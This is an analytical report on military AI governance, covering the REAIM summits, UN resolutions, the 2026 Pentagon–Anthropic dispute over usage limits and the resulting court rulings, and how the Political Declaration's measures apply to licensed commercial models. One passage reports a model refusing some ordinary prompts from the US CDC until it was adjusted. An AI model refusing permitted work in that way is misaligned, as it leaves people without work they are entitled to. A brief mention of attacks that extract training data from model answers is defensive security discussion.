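The Global Commission on REAIM, an expert group that the Dutch government set up after the first summit, published its final report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. In the Pathways, the endorsing states take note of the report and adopt the idea in its title, that developers and armed forces should consider responsible use from the earliest planning stage. According to RSIS, the Pathways reflect the Commission's three guiding principles in general terms but only two of its five core recommendations: to ground military AI in law and ethics, and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.

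The other three recommendations did not make it into the Pathways:

- a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons
- a permanent mechanism for dialogue
- a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build up their skills

Harjani and Liu attribute the first omission to the nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. The Blueprint addressed nuclear weapons, but the Pathways do not mention them. A UN vote in December 2025 supports this explanation up to a point. The General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted in favour, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. Yet Britain, France and the United States had already promised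 publicly never to leave a decision on nuclear use to AI. They evidently prefer to make that promise in their own words rather than accept it from the Assembly.

Cost may explain the other two omissions. Governments are slow to create new international bodies because someone has to pay for and staff them. Paragraph 24 includes a weaker version of the expert network, recommending regional centres of excellence and hubs for sharing knowledge. The dialogue mechanism has a better chance at the UN.

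### The resolutions at the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, number 79/239, on 24 December 2024. *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Member states also asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons, and to report back. That focus made room for subjects such as intelligence analysis and decision support, which tend to get less attention in debates about "killer robots". The UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that the First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Only North Korea and Russia opposed it. The United States and China voted in favour,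 according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *'군사분야 AI' 결의안, 한국 주도로 유엔 1위원회서 채택*.

The secretary-general's first report on the subject appeared in June 2025. That December the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. The United States had supported the first resolution about a year earlier but opposed the second, even though the new resolution committed states to little more than discussion. The Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) was to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

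The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. Experts described how armed forces use AI to find targets and to recommend courses of action to commanders. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement, and that errors could then kill civilians or escalate a conflict. The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information and a pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of these, and Russia's representative flatly opposed binding measures. Participants did largely agree that further talks would be useful.

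Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, suggested that states spend the following months working out what the Assembly should do next. This led to a third Dutch–Korean resolution, which the First Committee adopted on 30 October 2026 with 171 votes in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's drafts in December. If states agree to hold the dialogue regularly, it could come close to the permanent mechanism that the Global Commission wanted.

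Some observers have suggested that the UN track drew support away from the summit in A Coruña. Harjani and Liu call this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both. The two sponsors did mean the tracks to complement each other, but other governments may have seen the choice differently. A foreign ministry with few staff might reasonably vote for the UN resolution and not endorse the summit document. The levels of support are also hard to compare, because the 171 states that voted in October supported further discussion, while the 45 that endorsed the Pathways backed recommendations about how their own armed forces should behave.

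The UN's separate talks on autonomous weapons also reached a decision in 2026, but it concerns what weapons do, not the models inside them. In early September, experts from the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a working description that covers one or more weapons that can identify, select and engage a target by force without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Killer-Roboter* (2026) noted that the parties did not publish the document. In October, 163 states voted in the First Committee for negotiations on such weapons, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The convention's parties decide by consensus, however, and their review conference in November agreed only to a softer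 mandate. An expert group has two years to elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributed the softer mandate to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The September description would cover a drone that picks and attacks its own targets, even if it ran a small program that its manufacturer wrote for that purpose, but not a large language model that suggests targets to an officer who then decides.

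### Where the talks go next

The Pathways refer to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but the A Coruña summit ended without naming one, and as of early December 2026 no government appears to have offered to host the next summit. South Korea's vice foreign minister, Jeong Yeon-doo, met the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, in Seoul on 13 November. The Korea Times' *S. Korea, UN discuss N. Korean nuclear issue, military AI* (2026) reports that he recalled the summit his country had hosted with the Netherlands and promised that South Korea would stay active in the field. The article does not mention a fourth summit. Harjani and Liu think middle powers could keep the summits going without the United States or China. They would like a future summit to work on practical safeguards instead of drafting a fourth document.

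UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, told the A Coruña summit that REAIM was at an inflection point, and UNIDIR (2026) has since argued that future efforts need to fit with the growing UN processes. In the summer of 2026 UNIDIR created another venue, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, where it planned to open a forum for governments, companies and researchers on 22 October. According to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026), Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. But he said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to pay for the centre, which is modest support but more than the five together have given any REAIM document.

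The Security Council debated the subject on 24 November. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, repeated there that killer robots must have no place in the future. The Iranian site Javan Online reported in *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026) that he also asked for urgent confidence-building measures, including direct channels of communication, and said that everyone should worry about the concentration of power in a few countries and companies.

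## How do commercial models reach armed forces, and who limits their use?

Armed forces obtain general-purpose models in three main ways. A defence ministry can sign a contract with the developer, buy a defence contractor's product that contains a model, or download an open-weight model. The route affects who can change or withdraw the model and who knows what soldiers do with it. The developer usually keeps the training records whichever route the ministry takes.

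Developers also set terms of use that limit what customers may do with a model. In 2026 these terms caused a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US firm that develops the Claude models. Court papers from the dispute give an unusually detailed account of how a frontier model works in military use.

### Contracts with developers

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement to work on integrating AI across the department, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models, beginning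 with Google's Gemini.

The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. Such checks concern a firm's security, not how it trained its model. Government lawyers conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which suggests that the Pentagon cannot examine its other suppliers' models in much depth either.

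Once Anthropic had supplied a Claude model for the Pentagon's national security systems, it could not access, alter or shut down that copy, whereas a developer that hosts a model can replace it overnight. The model did not change through use, and Anthropic could not patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested, and the Pentagon decided when to install it.

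Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave this evidence, and he had an interest in showing that his company could not interfere. But the government did not rebut it. In March 2026 an official warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but his second statement, filed a week later, omitted that claim.

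Customers of the ordinary commercial version have less control. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using that version. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

### Models inside a contractor's product

Claude also reached the Pentagon through other companies. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov on the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, and defence contractors sold it products that ran on Claude or that they had used Claude to make. The partners were the ones who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy for defence work, so Anthropic's limits reached the armed forces through another firm's contract.

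A contractor does not normally have the training records, so it cannot pass them on to the military, but it can replace the model. After the dispute became public, one of Anthropic's partners switched from Claude to a competitor's model for a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. That was civilian work, but a defence contractor could do the same if its contract allowed it.

The contractor is also more likely than the developer to know what the military is doing with the product. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use,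 and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the firm had no objection to it. Officials still cited the remark as a reason for distrust, so other developers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models.

Even the government may struggle to find every place where its suppliers use a particular model. When the Pentagon told contractors to stop using Claude, trade associations said their members had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a note for federal contractors, describes a personnel or accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract. The ban covers what a contractor uses "as part of the performance of the contract", but it is unclear whether that includes such a tool.

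### Downloads

An armed force that downloads open weights can alter the model without dealing with the developer. Outsiders cannot withdraw the copy or see how the force uses it. But the force lacks the training records unless the developer has published them.

In the best-known example, Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at three Chinese institutions had adapted a version of Meta's Llama. Two of the institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned their system, ChatBIT, for military questions and dialogue, intending it to support intelligence work and operational decisions. Their paper did not show that Chinese units had used ChatBIT.

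Meta's licence for Llama prohibited military use, and the company said that any use by the Chinese armed forces was unauthorised. But it had no practical way to enforce the licence against them and no means of taking the model back. A few days after the report, Meta waived the restriction for US defence agencies and their contractors. Outsiders knew about ChatBIT only because its developers had published a paper.

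### The two uses that Anthropic refused

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values and intentions, running safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requiring users to agree to a usage policy. The distinction between training and policy later mattered in court. Training affects what a model will do for anyone who has a copy, but a policy is a promise by the customer, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing on the Pentagon's systems.

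The policy for defence work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of Claude in weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Lin found that, outside the later negotiations over the restrictions, they had only praised its performance.

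The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services.

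Amodei refused to allow Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because, he argued, it was not yet reliable enough given how grave a mistake could be. He refused its use for surveillance because, he argued, AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. An agency might, for example, use a model to combine many separate, lawfully held records into profiles of millions of people. In an email of 15 January, he told Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, not from any wish to second-guess military operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

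In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate "without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that was true, the two sides were mostly arguing about who had the right to set a limit. But Parnell's statement could not replace the contract terms, because it does not bind the department next year. A promise to stay within the law does not clearly exclude fully autonomous weapons either, because no treaty bans them.

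### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases. As an alternative, he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

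Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal determinations under two statutes, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and told contractors not to use it in defence work.

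Michael had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic might alter or disable its model during a war, that it had sought an "approval role" in operations, and that it had become hostile through the press. He later said the approval role referred to a meeting in December. According to him, Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. The day after Hegseth signed the determinations, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "we are very close here".

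OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. How strict its terms were is disputed. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department was "safety theater", but this is weak evidence about the terms because OpenAI had just taken his customer. Hegseth's January order is better evidence about the suppliers as a group, because any developer that signed a new contract under it would have had to accept lawful use as the general rule, whatever technical safeguards it then added.

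### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the designation under each statute in a separate court on 9 March. Lin, a federal district judge in California, suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with the firm. On 8 April the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

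The final rulings followed the same pattern. Lin set aside the first designation on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the second on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

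Much of the difference comes from the wording of the statutes. Under section 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress passed that provision in 2010 because it feared attacks through the global supply chain for information technology. Lin read it as covering covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and negotiated politely for months, so she found no basis for treating the firm as a potential saboteur.

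Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review explains that the section's definition covers anyone, not only adversaries, who might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions with malicious intent, take data from it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that manipulation does not require bad intent. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said that the judges took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, training Claude to decline certain tasks was enough to meet the definition. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other statute.

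Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words before it. Because the list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she read the phrase as covering only manipulation that is similarly hostile or deceptive. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She worried that the government could now label any contractor a supply risk for enforcing lawful restrictions it disliked. National Law Review makes a similar point about ordinary software. Under the majority's reading, a company that can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying might also count as a risk.

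The judges also looked at different parts of the technology. The D.C. Circuit had asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. Lin emphasised that Anthropic had no control over a delivered copy and that the usage policy was only a contract. The D.C. Circuit majority emphasised Anthropic's training of the model before delivery. Both descriptions can be true, because a firm that cannot switch off the Pentagon's copy could still train the next model to decline certain tasks. The Pentagon could, however, test that model before installing it.

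The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive, a difference the statutes do not explain. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment's protection of speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Both courts relied partly on the Pentagon's continued negotiations. Lin concluded from the email about being "very close" that Michael did not really fear sabotage. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Pentagon still wanted a deal after Anthropic had published its views on AI safety, and took this as a sign that those views were not the reason for the ban.

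Lin's reading of the email is persuasive about what Michael believed, since it is hard to see why an official would finish a contract with a firm he thought likely to poison its software. It is less decisive about whether the firm's speech or the contract caused the break. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract, but in his announcement he also attacked the firm's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and in his memorandum Michael expressly counted Anthropic's public statements against the firm.

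The courts also differed on how carefully the Pentagon had to proceed. Lin noted that the Pentagon's own rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it instead. She also found no discussion of milder measures. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of each system that used Claude.

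The September ruling gave the Pentagon most of what it wanted, because one valid designation was enough to keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the whole federal government. Government lawyers also conceded in the California case that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar defence contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

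Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its decision (docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). It argued that the decision exposed US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request by early December.

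### Who should decide

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability. Officers answer to a president chosen by voters and a Congress that writes the laws, whereas nobody elected Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. In an emergency, a commander may need to know within minutes whether a use counts as "autonomous warfare", and a contract term that the firm interprets gives the firm some influence over the answer. If several suppliers each wrote their own limits, soldiers might also have to follow different rules depending on which model their software contained.

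Anthropic's better argument is that a developer that has studied a model's failures may know the model is unfit for a task even when the task is legal, just as a truck maker may know that its truck can't safely carry a certain load. The Political Declaration's measures call for well-defined uses, and "all lawful uses" is too broad to meet that standard. Anthropic also offered to leave rather than claim a right to keep the contract on its own terms, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

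The reliability argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. A test could in principle show that Claude makes too many mistakes to control a weapon, and a better model might one day pass it. The objection to mass surveillance would remain even if the model worked perfectly, because it is a judgement about what a government should be allowed to do to its citizens. Legislators are the natural people to make that judgement, but Amodei argued that they had not caught up with the technology. Until they do, a firm that thinks a lawful use is wrong has a fair claim to refuse it.

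A firm's right to refuse a sale does not settle what should happen after a sale. The Pentagon has good reason to want supplies that won't stop mid-war. An advance agreement on a notice period and help in moving to another supplier would address much of that concern. Amodei had offered that help, and Hegseth, who had just called the firm a national security risk, required it to provide six more months of service.

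### What foreign governments can rely on

The dispute shows that a developer can limit military use without any state making a pledge. For roughly two years, the Pentagon used Claude under terms that prohibited two uses. Governments have still not agreed on rules for one of them, lethal autonomous warfare. But these terms could not reassure a rival state as a confidence-building measure should.

A foreign government is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it. It may not be able to read the contract either, since a firm's terms for defence customers can differ from those it publishes. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not have assured anyone abroad that the department was complying with the contract. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the firm was willing to consider exceptions by telephone, and a rival government would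 not have known about them.

The limits were also not written with foreigners in mind. The prohibition on surveillance protected Americans, while the same policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The prohibition on autonomous warfare mattered more to a rival state, but it applied only to Anthropic's models. The Pentagon could build an autonomous weapon with another supplier's model, or with purpose-built software, without breaking any promise to Anthropic.

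When the Pentagon objected to the terms on Claude's use, it had a replacement supplier within hours, although removing Claude from its systems was expected to take months. A government pledge covering every model its forces use would still apply after a change of supplier, but the government could abandon it.

Foreign officials learned from Hegseth's January memorandum that the Pentagon now wants no contractual limits on its AI beyond the law. This was useful to know and was not in Anthropic's usage policy. They could read the memorandum because the Pentagon published it, and they learned how the limits had worked in practice largely because Anthropic went to court.

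## Do the Declaration's measures fit a model the military did not build?

The Political Declaration's ten measures apply to "military AI capabilities", a term the Declaration does not define. The lack of a definition hardly matters for software that an air force commissions itself, but a model that a firm trained for the general market becomes military, if at all, when an armed force adopts it.

### Whose capabilities?

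The Declaration's definition of AI is clearly broad enough to cover a language model that summarises reports. In the text the U.S. State Department published, AI means the ability of machines to perform tasks "that would otherwise require human intelligence", such as drawing conclusions or generating recommendations. An application may steer a physical machine or work "purely in the digital realm".

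It is less clear when a model the military did not build counts as a state's military capability. The Declaration's opening paragraph describes states as "developing" military AI capabilities and concerns the responsible use of "their" capabilities. Measure B, on lawful use, also says "their". A hosted model that a ministry only licenses is not clearly one of the state's own capabilities.

On one reading, a ministry that uses a model has a military AI capability, whoever trained it, and all ten measures apply. The endorsing states promise to carry out the measures when "developing, deploying, or using" AI, and the "or" suggests that a state that only uses a system has duties too. Measure F, on auditable records, covers how capabilities "are developed" without specifying who develops them. Steene and Jenks count payroll and accounting software as military AI capabilities, and armed forces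 presumably buy much of that software from ordinary suppliers.

The measures can also be read as assuming that the military runs the design process. Under measure H, states should ensure that systems are "designed and engineered" for their intended functions. Under measure C, senior officials should oversee development, which makes most sense if they can stop a project before anyone builds it. The measures apply at "relevant stages" of a system's life cycle, so a ministry could argue that the stage when the developer trained the model was not relevant, and count only its own work as development, such as writing instructions for the model, connecting it to files or fine-tuning it.

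The adoption reading fits the Declaration's scope better. If the measures covered only what a military designs, a state could escape several of them by buying its AI, and the drafters can hardly have wanted that. But they seem to have written the individual clauses with military projects in mind, so a state that accepts the adoption reading takes on some measures that it can't fully carry out.

The developer has no duties under either reading. AGORA classifies the Declaration as applying primarily to government, not the private sector. Shoker and colleagues, writing when only the February 2023 version existed, suggested that governments could add measures for foundation models to commitments such as the Declaration, so they evidently thought something was missing.

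The uncertainty also makes the Declaration less useful for building confidence. Suppose a government announces that its personnel can audit the data sources behind all its military AI. A neighbour that doesn't know which reading the government uses can't tell whether the announcement covers the licensed models or only what the ministry added to them.

Writers also disagree about which military tasks count. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI report, use "military AI capability" only for AI in operational activities, such as command, intelligence, weapons and cyber operations. They exclude logistics, health services and personnel management because most of these raise fewer concerns under international law. They were defining the scope of their study, not interpreting the Declaration, and Steene and Jenks are a better guide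 to what its drafters intended. Still, a ministry with thousands of software licences might prefer the narrower meaning. It works tolerably well when each program has one function, but staff can move a general-purpose model from logistics to operations in an afternoon without buying or altering anything.

### What each measure takes

The table applies the adoption reading to a closed model that a ministry licenses and the developer hosts.

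| Measure | What a state needs to meet it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| A: adopt the principles | Policies and orders for its own forces | Armed force |
| B: lawful use | Legal advice, a known use and evidence of how the model behaves | Both, mainly the armed force |
| C: senior oversight | Officials who can approve or stop development and deployment | Both |
| D: minimize unintended bias | Knowledge of the training data and tests of the output | Both |
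| E: appropriate care | Careful staff during development, deployment and use | Both |
| F: auditable development | Records of methods, data sources and design | Developer |
| G: trained personnel | Courses for users and approvers, and knowledge of the model's limits | Both, mainly the armed force |
| H: well-defined uses | A written use and a design that serves it | Both |
| I: testing and assurance | Tests for the defined use and notice of changes to the model | Both |
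| J: safeguards against failure | Ways to notice unintended behaviour and to stop it | Both, mainly the armed force |

"Both" covers different situations. For measure C, a defence minister can closely supervise the deployment of a licensed model, but the minister's only power over its original development is to refuse to adopt it. For measure D, testers can look for bias in the output even if they have never seen the training data. Goussac and Boulanin warn that harmful bias is difficult to find in a system's design because the datasets are so large, and that existing tests are expensive and far from comprehensive.

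### Records the ministry has never seen

Measure F is the hardest to meet. It reserves the audit of a system's development records for the state's own defence personnel, but with a licensed model, they work outside the firm that developed it. The developer may supply a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and known limits, but an auditor would want to check the developer's summary against the records.

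The data sources may matter most. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that AI systems consist of familiar hardware and software, and that what they learn from data sets them apart. In their view, training data is the underlying specification for a system's behavior. If so, an auditor without the data is checking a product without its specification. They add that the training data of commercial models often includes personal information that firms collected from public websites or bought from data brokers. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI systems entirely separate from commercial foundation models, which goes well beyond measure F.

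An audit of the data would also have limits, because nobody could read billions of documents and predict how the model would answer a particular question. But auditors could use the records to answer narrower questions, such as whether the training data included the ministry's test material, how much of the data is in the language of the region where the force operates, or which requests the developer trained the model to refuse.

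US procurement law makes these records harder to get. Under *227.7202-1 Policy*, part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon buys commercial software on the licence terms customarily offered to the public, unless those terms conflict with procurement law or do not meet its needs. It may not require sellers to hand over technical information that they do not customarily give the public, except information about specific modifications. The rule was still in the DFARS text that took effect on 7 May 2026. A parallel rule on technical data for commercial products, *227.7102-1 Policy*, is somewhat looser, and lets the Pentagon acquire data necessary for proper installation, operation or handling when what commercial users receive is "not sufficient for military purposes".

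A language model probably counts as commercial software. If it does, the Pentagon's default purchasing rule conflicts with the measure that US officials drafted. The rule was presumably meant to keep commercial suppliers from avoiding military customers, and it is sensible enough for software such as a word processor. A developer can still volunteer its training records, and the Pentagon can choose to buy only from firms that do.

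A ministry can at least keep its own records. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, recommend that the state log each model's version, the prompts, any human interventions and the resulting actions. Their proposed design is untested, but keeping such logs is ordinary good practice. An investigator could use them to establish what an officer asked and what the model answered, but might not learn why the model refused a request or left something out, because the explanation may be in the developer's records. The logs also would not satisfy measure F, which concerns how a system was developed, because they begin only when the ministry starts using it.

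### A use defined after the design

Under Measure H, a military AI capability should have a well-defined use and a design that serves it. A ministry can write down a use for a licensed model in a page or two, but the developer designed the model earlier and for other customers as well. Goussac and Boulanin advise armed forces to write explicit, testable requirements before inviting tenders, because safeguards may be difficult to add afterwards. When the model already exists, a ministry's requirements can help it choose between products but do not shape their design.

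The ministry's best reply is that its "capability" is the whole system, of which the model is one component. Goussac and Boulanin themselves describe AI as typically an enabling technology inside something larger. The ministry's engineers could build a tool that accepts only logistics reports, gives the model fixed instructions and returns every summary in the same format. They would have designed that tool to summarize logistics reports, even though nobody designed the model specifically for that use.

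This is a reasonable way to meet measure H, and for a licensed model it may be the only way. It works less well the more freedom the tool gives its users. A chat window connected to a ministry's files has hardly any engineered purpose, and a tester learns almost nothing from a description of its use as "staff assistance". Steene and Jenks warn that unintended functions and outcomes are more likely when the use is defined more vaguely. A general-purpose model has many functions that the ministry never asked for, some of which the developer deliberately included for other customers.

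### Testing a product that changes

Under measure I, testing takes place within the defined use, so a vague use leads to vague tests. Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks), but these scores are a poor substitute for testing a particular military use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that firms and officials have wrongly treated improvements in broad, unrelated abilities as evidence that a model is fit for war. A proper evaluation would have to show how the model performs in uncertain, unfamiliar situations. A good general score may help a ministry draw up a shortlist, but the ministry must then test the model on the intended task.

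The ministry can run many of those tests without access to the weights, because they only require giving the model inputs and checking its outputs. But Measure I also covers security, and some attacks need only that same access. Khlaaf and colleagues describe attacks that recover pieces of training data from a model's answers alone. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own reports would need to check whether a user could make the model reveal them.

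Under the second sentence of measure I, states should monitor the critical safety features of "self-learning or continuously updating" systems. Steene and Jenks discuss systems that learn in the field, but a licensed language model usually changes only when the developer replaces it. A hosted model that changes every few weeks arguably counts as continuously updating, while one replaced yearly probably does not. The ministry should test each new version either way, because measure I calls for testing across the whole life cycle and the earlier results came from a different model.

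Goussac and Boulanin discuss the same difficulty as "AI as a service", in which the supplier provides continuous updates, usually over a cloud platform. Military buyers traditionally assume that they will receive a finished product and can test it against requirements fixed in advance, but neither assumption holds for such a service. Wei and Shu add that even a beneficial update may change what errors a model makes or which requests it will process. They recommend that buyers secure the right to keep a particular version (pinning) and to return to an earlier one (rollback). Both would make measure I easier to meet. However, a ministry that pins a version also keeps any faults the developer has since corrected, so it would have to decide periodically whether those faults are worse than the risk of new ones.

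### Noticing that something is wrong

Measure J covers both detecting unintended behaviour and responding to it. Responding is fairly easy with a licensed language model, because an administrator can close the accounts or cut the connection without asking the developer. But staff then need another way to do the work, and a headquarters without one will hesitate to switch the model off. Wei and Shu therefore propose that every system have a fallback mode for when its model is unavailable.

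Detection is harder. Steene and Jenks mention a self-destructing space rocket, and instruments can compare its flight with its planned path. But a summary that leaves out a damaged bridge may read as smoothly as one that mentions it. To catch the omission, somebody has to compare the summary with the original report, and the ministry bought the model so that its staff would not have to read every report.

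It may also be unclear whose intentions count. If a developer trains its model to refuse certain questions about weapons, a refusal during an operation is what the developer intended, but the officer who asked the question would call it a failure. Measure J presumably refers to the state's intentions, but the ministry can't prepare for such refusals unless the developer describes them or the ministry's own testers find them.

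### An invented example

Suppose a defence ministry licenses a developer's hosted language model to summarise logistics reports about fuel, spare parts and road conditions. The ministry's engineers write down what the model will be used for and compare several hundred of its summaries with the original reports. The clerks who will use the model take a short course on its limits.

At this point the ministry meets most of the measures. It has adopted the principles (A), its staff take care (E) and have had training (G), and its tests match the defined use (I). A clerk who doubts a summary can open the original, and an administrator can turn the model off (J). Measure B is easy to meet because the law of armed conflict has little to do with summaries of fuel deliveries. Measure C requires senior oversight only of high-consequence applications. Measure D fits less well, because the ministry can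 look for bias only in the output. Measure H also fits less well, because the use is explicit but the developer did not design the model for it.

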